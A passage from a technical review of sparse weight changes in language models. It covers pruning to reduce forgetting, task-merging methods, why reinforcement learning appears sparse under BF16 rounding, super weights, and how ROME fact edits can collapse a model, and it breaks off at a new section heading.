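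Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, trim the weight change specifically to undo forgetting. Their method, FAPM, scores each entry by its size minus a penalty for being large relative to the pretrained weight $w_i$:

$$S_i = |\Delta_i| - \overline{|w|}\,\frac{|\Delta_i|}{|w_i|} = |\Delta_i|\left(1 - \frac{\overline{|w|}}{|w_i|}\right)$$

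Here $\overline{|w|}$ is the average size of the weights in the matrix. The second form shows that the score is positive only if the pretrained weight was larger than average, so when FAPM keeps the top 10% of entries, it normally keeps only changes to large weights. Suppose the average is 0.02. A change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.04 scores 0.0005, while a change of 0.002 to a weight of 0.01 scores −0.002, whereas magnitude trimming would rank the second change higher.

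Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on eight tasks, one at a time, and removed 90% of each change without rescaling. They measured old abilities by the average of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and a Chinese exam benchmark. For Llama, the average new-task score was 0.814 with FAPM and 0.816 with the full change, a relative loss of 0.25%. Old abilities averaged 0.611, against 0.613 before fine-tuning, a loss of 0.33%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages.) These are the Llama results for two of the tasks, which both involve answering questions from text:

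| Method | Old abilities after WikiQA | WikiQA | Old abilities after SQuAD | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.620 | 0.913 | 0.620 | 0.371 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.124 | 0.966 | 0.156 | 0.646 |
| Average of old and new weights | 0.126 | 0.958 | 0.473 | 0.639 |
| Largest 10% of changes | 0.129 | 0.964 | 0.332 | 0.641 |
| LoRA | 0.620 | 0.955 | 0.595 | 0.648 |
| FAPM, 10% of changes | 0.629 | 0.964 | 0.606 | 0.637 |

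Going by this table, 90% sparsity alone isn't enough to restore old abilities. After WikiQA, keeping only the largest 10% of changes left the model nearly as damaged as full fine-tuning did, while FAPM kept the same number of changes and restored everything. But elsewhere the paper reports 0.621 for old abilities after the same magnitude trimming on WikiQA, which would leave FAPM almost no advantage there. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the two results.

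Full fine-tuning also did unusually severe damage in these experiments. After fine-tuning on WikiQA, Llama scored zero on both GSM8K and HumanEval, perhaps because it had switched to giving very short answers. Much of the ability a model loses in this way is easy to recover. Averaging the weights is a useful dense comparison because it shrinks every change without deleting any, but the results include only one mixture per task. A mixture with less of the fine-tuned weights might have kept more old abilities.

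The experiments with LoRA are better evidence that the choice of entries matters. Huang and colleagues multiplied LoRA's two thin matrices together and trimmed the resulting dense change. Training on medical questions had lowered the model's score on old abilities from 0.620 to 0.565. Removing the 3% of entries ranked lowest by their scoring rule, which are relatively large changes to weights that had been small, raised it to 0.615, while the medical score fell from 0.640 to 0.632. They did not run a control that removed a random 3%, which would show how much of the recovery came from the scoring rule.

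Trimming also lowered scores much more after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Removing 90% of the weight change for SQuAD lowered the new-task score from 0.648 to 0.456 with LoRA, but only from 0.646 to 0.637 with full fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suspect that a low-rank change has fewer redundant entries.

### A different trimming level for each matrix

FAPM and TIES usually remove the same share of every matrix. TADrop, a method from *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), sets the share separately for each tensor (a single weight matrix or vector). It keeps a share equal to the median size of the tensor's changes divided by their 95th percentile. If the median is 0.0002 and the 95th percentile is 0.001, TADrop keeps the largest 20% of the changes. If the median is 0.0005 instead, it keeps 50%, because the change is spread over more entries. It would keep about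 34% of normally distributed changes.

TADrop then scales up the remaining entries so that the tensor's change has its original length. This scales them much less than DARE's formula does. In the TIES example, trimming task A's change to three of five entries removes less than 1% of its length, so TADrop would multiply the remaining entries by 1.008, while DARE's formula would multiply them by 1.67. In a test on eight image classification tasks, Luo and colleagues got an average accuracy of 90.8% with length-preserving rescaling, 86.8% with no rescaling and 71.1% with DARE's formula. Yu and colleagues had seen the same problem when they combined magnitude trimming with DARE's rescaling and the GSM8K score fell from 46.7 to 0.4.

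TADrop beat uniform trimming by 1.3 to 4.1 points in four comparisons where both methods kept the same total share of entries. On RoBERTa with TIES, for instance, merged models averaged 69.6 with TADrop and 65.6 with uniform trimming. But this version of TADrop also used 32 validation examples per task to adjust its levels. Without them, it scored 67.5 on RoBERTa with TIES, and in another of the four comparisons it scored 68.4 against 68.5 for uniform trimming, though the shares kept may differ slightly in these cases. When Luo and colleagues merged three 32-billion-weight models, the version without validation data improved results by only 0.2 points with TIES and 0.4 with simple addition of the changes, but by 4.2 with a method that keeps some separate information for each task.

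### Combining supervised and reinforcement-learning changes

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used trimming to combine two weight changes that differ far more than those in most merging studies. Both were made to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The supervised change was about 30 times as large in norm. The two changes had opposite signs for 44.9% of the weights, which Yuan and colleagues describe as severe interference.

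That figure is less alarming than it seems because two unrelated changes would disagree on about half of the weights. Keeping only the largest 10% of each change cut the conflicts to 7.1% of the remaining reinforcement-learning entries, but chance would produce a similar drop. If the two sets of remaining entries were in unrelated positions, a tenth of them would overlap and half of those would disagree, giving 5%.

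Their method, DoTS, keeps the largest 30% of each change, restores its length and searches for the best two multipliers using 64 unlabeled problems. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 |
| One after the other | 48.2 |
| Merged with DARE | 14.5 |
| Merged with TIES | 37.8 |
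| DoTS | 49.3 |
| DoTS without trimming | 49.1 |

DARE's poor result fits its known weakness with large weight changes. In TIES, the supervised change is much larger, so it can determine the sign in most conflicts. But DoTS did almost as well without trimming, so trimming can't explain most of its success. With both multipliers fixed at 1, trimming raised the score by 0.9 points, and searching for better multipliers raised the trimmed model's score by another 1.5 points.

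### Why a trimmed model is not a sparsely trained one

These results show that a model can often do its new task without most of a dense weight change. They don't show that there is one small set of weights that matters, because DARE chooses which changes to keep at random. Two random selections at $p = 0.9$ share only about a tenth of the changes they keep, yet either can work.

Training under a mask might not find the same solution as removing most of the weight change after dense training, because under a mask the free weights adapt to the others being frozen. In Hui and colleagues' comparison, freezing half of the weights during training worked better than resetting half of them afterwards.

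Random masks and DARE both compensate for missing weights by making the remaining changes larger. Xu and Zhang's best learning rates rose roughly in inverse proportion to density, and DARE scales up the changes it keeps by the same rule. Training can work at much lower densities, however. A 7B model learned to classify film reviews with only 0.001% of its weights trainable, while DARE broke a 7B mathematics model when it kept 1% of the change. The film reviews were an easier task, but training can also use each new gradient to correct errors from earlier large steps, which DARE cannot do.

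## Sparse weight changes in reinforcement learning and whether they explain low forgetting

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, even when training is free to change all of them, and it tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Most of this sparsity comes from rounding away very small changes. The source of the training answers explains the low forgetting better than the sparsity does, so the low forgetting is not strong evidence for sparse methods in general.

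### Learning from the model's own answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model supplies the answers, and training makes each of them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several answers to each question itself, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The two losses are

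$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}[\log \pi(y|x)], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)]$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the source of the supplied answers. The advantage $A$ measures how much better an answer scored than the model's other answers to the same question. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Researchers call training data on-policy when it comes from the current version of the model.

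In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time and tested it on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. The answers for supervised training came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved slightly.

| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
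|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On the exam questions and puzzles, the model learned more from reinforcement learning than from supervised fine-tuning and did no worse on other tasks, so learning less can't explain its low forgetting there. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made a fairer comparison by measuring how much each method forgets across a range of new-task scores. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model with different settings on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Old-task scores stayed almost flat as reinforcement learning improved the new task, but fell substantially as supervised fine-tuning improved it, most sharply in mathematics.

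### How much of the model changes

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after each stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly every weight matrix and had nearly full rank, unlike LoRA's low-rank changes.

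They then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered during training. After a full run, they identified the weights that had changed, then repeated the run from the starting model with all other weights frozen. They did this with PRIME, which trains on the model's own answers, and with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers that can come from other models. The runs with frozen weights scored 2.4 points higher than the full runs on mathematics for PRIME and 1.6 points higher on a mix of reasoning tests for DPO.

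The two final models were also nearly the same. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and with PRIME, 90.5% did. All of the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is loose. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005, so a typical weight would need around 200 steps in one direction to move that far. The mask came from a completed full run, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked these weights in advance.

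Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve earlier abilities better because it updates far fewer weights. But they didn't measure forgetting, and their ablations suggest that the sparsity comes from the training data. Supervised training on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in a model that had already had supervised training on similar data, but only 7–8% in models that hadn't. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model barely changed the sparsity (68.8% of weights unchanged without it and 69.8% with it).

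### What rounding hides

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with weights stored in float32, a 32-bit format, instead of BF16. Performance was identical, but the sparsity disappeared.

BF16 rounds away any movement smaller than about half the gap between neighboring stored values. If each training step moves a weight by 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 needs some 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, while smaller weights need far fewer and larger ones far more:

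| Weight near | Gap between stored values | Change needed to show | Aligned steps of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 61 |
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 490 |

With a learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for supervised training of language models, the weight near 0.02 would need only about six steps in the same direction to change its rounded value. Supervised training usually takes larger steps than reinforcement learning, so more of its changes remain after rounding.

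A weight that looks unchanged in BF16 may still have moved by up to about 0.4% of its size in a more precise copy. The tolerance that Mukherjee and colleagues used also hides changes in very small weights. It counts a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged, although BF16 represents them as different values. With a much stricter tolerance, the share of unchanged weights in the model at the top of their range drops from 96.0% to 71.8%.

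Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both copies during training. They ran five kinds of reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and compared the weights before and after each update. Only 0.6–0.7% of the BF16 weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights did. In one GRPO run, they also counted changes in other formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
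|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16, finer than BF16 at typical weight sizes | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, coarser than BF16 | 0.066% |

The training was dense in 32-bit precision, and the apparent sparsity depended on the number format. In models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of BF16 weights did not change in each update.

Miahi and Belilovsky found the same pattern in smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and identified the learning rate as the main factor controlling it. A higher rate makes more changes visible in BF16, but rates above about 0.000005 destabilized their reinforcement learning. At the stable rates, most of the changes in each step were therefore too small to show in BF16. Even between models eight steps apart, more than 98% of the weights looked the same.

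### Where reinforcement learning moves the weights

Rounding explains why many small weight changes are invisible, but it may not explain where the visible ones occur. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) accepts that BF16 amplifies the sparsity but argues that the underlying cause is a consistent bias toward changing certain weights. Using a test for unchanged weights suited to BF16, it finds that 36–92% of weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised training. Raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity disappear, as the rounding account predicts.

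Separate runs from one starting model tend to change the same weights. The paper compares five published models trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and algorithms. For one attention matrix, the overlap between pairs of runs (the number of weights that changed in both, divided by the number that changed in either) averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The visible changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. Mukherjee and colleagues had also found more overlap than expected by chance, even between runs with different algorithms and data.

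The visible changes favored small weights and avoided what the paper calls principal weights, the sensitive weights that the LIFT method selects for training. The paper uses principal weights as a stand-in for weights with high curvature. If reinforcement learning really avoids changing high-curvature weights, then by the curvature argument it should cause less forgetting.

Some of this pattern could still come from rounding. Small weights need smaller movements to change their stored values, so they will register as changed more often even if training moves all weights equally. Principal weights are often large, so their changes are more likely to be lost to rounding. The paper found that much of the remaining overlap with principal weights came from the small ones.

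To test whether the pretrained weights determine the pattern, the paper rotated or rearranged parts of two layers without changing the model's output. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, which shows that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged. But rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its individual entries, which affects which changes BF16 rounding hides, so the test can't separate the effects of curvature from those of rounding.

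Comparing whole matrices avoids the problem of counting individual weights. In a comparison of two versions of a 14-billion-weight model with similar mathematics scores, reinforcement learning barely altered the strongest directions in the weight matrices, while supervised training rotated them much more. However, smaller changes also tend to cause less rotation, and the supervised change in Yuan and colleagues' merging experiment was about 30 times as large as the reinforcement-learning one. Comparing changes of equal size would show whether the direction of the reinforcement-learning change also reduces rotation.

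*The Path Not Taken* also trained a 1.5-billion-weight model through several fixed masks. These are average scores on four mathematics tests after 500 steps:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 56.9 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random weights | 74% | 56.9 |

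Training only principal weights gave the lowest score, and a mask that favored small or non-principal weights nearly matched full training. The scores differ by only a few points. They measure new learning, so they don't show whether avoiding principal weights protects old abilities.

### Random subsets can learn too

Learning doesn't require updating the particular weights that reinforcement learning tends to change, since Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of the weights worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training a random 1% also worked better than training only the first or last layer at the same density.

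This seems to conflict with the table above, where a random mask that trained 74% of the weights fell short of full training. The learning rate may explain the difference. Adewuyi and colleagues raised it a hundredfold for their 1% masks, while *The Path Not Taken* lists a single rate of 0.000001 for its main experiments. At a fixed rate, a masked model may learn more slowly.

Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that each step of reinforcement learning needs to move the model in only a few directions. They estimated about 44 important directions in a model with half a billion weights that was learning to sort names. If each direction is spread thinly over all the weights, almost any large enough random subset can approximate the required movement. But performance fell sharply when only 0.01% of the weights were trainable, which is still about 49,000 weights. The argument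 gives a reason why random masks can work, but no way to predict how many weights they need.

These experiments show that a sparse set of changed weights can recur across runs even when the model could have learned the task by changing other weights. The experiments didn't measure forgetting, and the masked runs collapsed more often than full training did.

### KL divergence as a rival explanation

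Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whichever training method caused it. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over questions from the new task:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the fine-tuned model gives much less probability to answers that the original model often gave. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

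Models with the same accuracy can have very different KL divergences. In the toy task that Shenfeld and colleagues designed, a network sees a handwritten digit and gets credit for any label of the right parity, so every even label is correct for a picture of a 4. Here is an invented version with just four labels:

| Model | Label 0 | Label 2 | Label 1 | Label 3 | Accuracy | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
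| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 70% | 0 |
| Keeps its preference among even labels | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 0.59 |
| Almost always answers 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% | 1.50 |

Supervised training that labels every even digit 0 pushes the network towards the last row. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels equally and starts from the network's existing answers, so it tends towards the middle row.

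There is a short proof of why filtering a model's own answers keeps it close to the original. Let $p$ be the original distribution over answers, $S$ the set of correct answers and $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot\,|\,S)) - \log p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the closest choice is $p(\cdot\,|\,S)$, the original distribution with its wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this to reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well.

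For the toy experiment, they pretrained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for:

| Measurement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
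| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |
| Weight change weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change (its strongest direction) | 0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The figures for weight changes come only from the toy network, so they don't show how much better KL divergence predicts forgetting than weight changes do in language models.

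Shenfeld and colleagues also ran two toy experiments that go beyond correlation. In the first, they calculated the correct labels that would move the network least from its original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, they used supervised training to fit another network to the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, and it learned and forgot about as much as the original. In this setting, what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

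In larger experiments, the relationship was weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks. (Its square, the closest equivalent of $R^2$ for a straight-line fit, is only 0.27.) Here are some of their results with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model:

| Training | KL divergence | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, supervised on the model's own initial answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
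| Exam questions, supervised on another model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Exam questions, GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO had the lowest KL divergence and the smallest loss. But KL divergence on the new task is a poor way to compare forgetting across tasks, because a divergence of 3.0 came with a 14-point loss on one task, while 34.9 came with almost none on another. Chen and colleagues estimated each value from only 100 examples, which may account for some of the scatter.

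Both groups conclude that training on the model's current answers is the main reason for low forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the explicit KL penalty made little difference in most cases. A simpler reinforcement-learning method without GRPO's advantage estimate taught the models less but also caused little forgetting. Supervised training could cause almost as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Training only on answers from the initial model wasn't enough to achieve this.

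Reinforcement learning does not always protect against forgetting. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, Chen and colleagues found that it began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already produced.

### Cause, symptom or rounding effect

The float32 experiment is the most direct evidence that sparsity does not cause low forgetting, because dense weight changes performed just as well. However, Shenfeld and colleagues describe the result in one sentence and do not report old-task scores separately, so it is weaker evidence about forgetting than about learning.

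The learning rates in *Retaining by Doing* provide a second, indirect check on whether sparsity explains low forgetting. Chen and colleagues list a rate of 0.0001 for their two smallest models, with no separate rate for reinforcement learning. A single step of that size would change the stored value of a weight near 0.02, so these runs probably changed most of the weights. The models' scores on other tasks still fell by less than 2 points after GRPO. Measuring the sparsity of the weight changes would test whether most weights did change.

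Sparsity doesn't seem to be enough to prevent forgetting, either. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers produced one of the sparsest weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, but nearly the same method caused severe forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The models and learning rates differed, so the weight changes may not have been equally sparse in both studies.

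The evidence best fits the view that sparsity is mostly a side effect of the training conditions. When a model trains on its own answers at a low learning rate, most weights change only slightly, and rounding to BF16 erases many of those changes. The same conditions may also limit forgetting, so sparsity and low forgetting could occur together without one causing the other. The direction of the changes could still help limit forgetting if reinforcement learning avoids sensitive weights even after accounting for rounding and the size of the changes.

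A mask limits which weights supervised fine-tuning can change, but changes to those weights can still push the model towards answers it would rarely have given, so masking doesn't recreate the conditions of reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of sparsity, an experiment would need to vary the density of the weight change while keeping the training answers, new-task score and KL divergence the same.

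## How changing very few weights can damage a whole model

Even an extremely sparse weight change can ruin a model. In Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, setting one particular weight to zero turns the output into gibberish. This weight acts on every input, unlike a memory slot that is used for few texts, and its effect reaches all the later layers.

They receive it because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. After $L$ layers the vector is

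$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a^l + m^l)$$

where $h^0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s attention step and feed-forward block. Anything an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, compared removing that one weight, which they call a super weight, with removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight itself:

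| Llama-7B | Average accuracy, seven tasks | Guessing a passage's last word | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 73.5 | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 0.5 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 69.9 | 6.08 |

Super weights can be found by looking for extreme activations. Output $j$ of a down-projection is $y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}x_k$, a sum over thousands of inputs. Suppose one input is 100 and its weight is 2, while 11,000 others have a typical size of 0.5 and weights around 0.02 with random signs. The single product contributes 200, and all the others together contribute only about 1. An extreme output therefore points to an extreme input multiplied by a large weight. In Llama-7B, the extreme input and output both appear in layer 2, at input 7003 and output 3968, so the super weight is the one connecting them. One prompt is enough to find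 it. Any others can be found by removing that weight and repeating the search until the extreme activations are mostly gone. Most of the models examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

The spike stays in the residual stream at the same size and position through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%. This can change the whole vector because layers usually normalize their input, dividing it by the typical size of its entries. If 4,095 entries have size 1 and one has size 200, normalization shrinks the ordinary entries to about 0.30. If the large entry drops to 50, they come out at 0.79, more than twice as large. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that the function of outliers is to rescale the other entries in this way.

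The spike explains only part of the damage. When Yu, Wang and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the spike, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They also found that removing the super weight makes common filler words much more likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%.

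Fine-tuning rarely changes a weight as drastically as setting a large weight to zero. Multiplying super weights by a factor somewhat above 1 slightly improved accuracy. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also have their super weights in the same places as the pretrained versions.

### Removing a critical weight and training it

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag later confirmed the effect of removing super weights in five models, in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they removed the two largest down-projection weights instead and saw no effect. They take this as a sign that not every language model has super weights, but they didn't search those five for activation spikes, so they may have removed the wrong weights.

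Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used another method to find critical components in some of the same model families. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order. Silencing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to cripple each of the 21 models, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. Silencing a down-projection output is a bigger change than removing one weight, because it has the same effect as zeroing the thousands of weights that feed it.

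In a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model, silencing all four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 1.6 million, but silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and silencing any one to at most 18.5. Scoring neurons one at a time would have made each of the four look nearly harmless.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried training critical weights instead of removing them. They froze everything else in OLMo-1B and trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%:

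| What training could change | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Random weights in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

The choice of weights to train in a sparse update can therefore determine whether the model learns or collapses. But most of the trained "super weights" were not super weights in the original sense, because Yu, Wang and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. The method section of the paper that trained them describes selecting weights by size, while its limitations section describes using the original coordinates. The random control was also run only once.

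Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse to changing isolated weights without coordinating them with the rest of the layer. But training the random weights worked, even though they were just as isolated. The weights' sensitivity is a more likely reason. AdamW probably moved both sets of weights about equally far, and by the curvature argument, equal changes do more damage when the weights are sensitive.

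Single critical weights may be less common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested several such models, and only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text after losing its three candidate super weights, each of which was in a different expert.

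### How ROME writes a fact into one matrix

Model editing changes a single fact in a trained model, such as who is president of the United States, without retraining it. One of the best-known methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a down-projection $W$ as a lookup table. The vector entering the matrix is a key that represents the subject ("the United States"), and the vector leaving it is a value that holds the model's information about that subject.

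ROME first picks a layer that matters for recalling facts. It computes the subject's key $k$, averaged over several random pieces of preceding text, and uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

$C$ summarizes the keys of a large sample of other text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions where those keys are large. The product $\hat W k$ is exactly $v_*$.

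In a toy example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the key $(1, 1)$ and the new value $(3, 0)$. The change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four entries change, as they do with LoRA. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, an edit like this changes about 1% of the weights but nearly every weight in the matrix it edits. It therefore changes the output for any key that overlaps with the edited one. In the toy example, the key $(1, -1)$ still produces its old value, but the output for $(1, 0)$ changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, -0.5)$.

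*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training. Much of the later work tests ROME well beyond that purpose.

### Single edits that collapse a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied ROME to CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences passed 1,000. This happened with 77 facts in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, or at most 0.4% of the edits. These are the worst cases:

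| Model | Perplexity | Guessing a passage's last word | Everyday physical reasoning (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 44.6% → 0% | 70.8% → 52.7% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 61.4% → 0% | 75.4% → 51.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 68.1% → 0.1% | 78.5% → 50.9% |

The facts themselves were unremarkable. One of the GPT-2 XL cases changed the creator of Minecraft from Microsoft to IBM.

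In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), the same group (Yang, Sun and colleagues) later traced the collapses to the denominator in ROME's formula. The denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits in GPT-J and 0.04 for the ones that caused collapse, which makes the weight change hundreds of times larger. The formula uses the key more than once, but ROME's published code computed it with random preceding text in some places and without it in another.

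The two versions are usually similar, but they differ sharply when the subject is the first token of the prompt, as in nearly all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapses. The first token gets an unusual internal vector because no tokens come before it. In the Llama 2 cases, the subjects instead ended in a period, and the cause remains unclear.

Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the collapses, but GPT-2 XL then learned only 5% of the problem facts and GPT-J only 31%. This method stored the edit under the averaged key, which the model doesn't produce when the subject comes first. Putting random text before the test prompts raised success to 100% in both models, though having to do this would be awkward in real use.

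### Gradual and sudden forgetting over many edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another. When they used the editing method ROME, the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at language tasks such as judging sentiment. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the models forget almost everything, and new edits began to fail.

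A single edit, rather than accumulated damage, caused the sudden collapse. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli applied the same edit to a fresh model, it disabled that model too, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Such edits are probably the same faulty ones that Yang, Sun and colleagues found. At GPT-J's rate of 85 faulty edits in 21,919, a random sequence would reach its first faulty edit after about 258 facts on average, which fits the observed range.

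GPT-J withstood more edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. It collapsed after about 1,400 edits and had forgotten roughly a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. The edit that triggered this was harmless in an unedited model, so in this case accumulated damage from earlier edits contributed to the collapse.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model gradually, as ROME and MEMIT do. When Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J and limited how far its weights could move, the model forgot earlier edits much faster than it did with ROME. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 37.3 to 37.5 with ROME, to 99.8 with MEMIT and to 2,170 with similarly limited fine-tuning.

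### Growing norms

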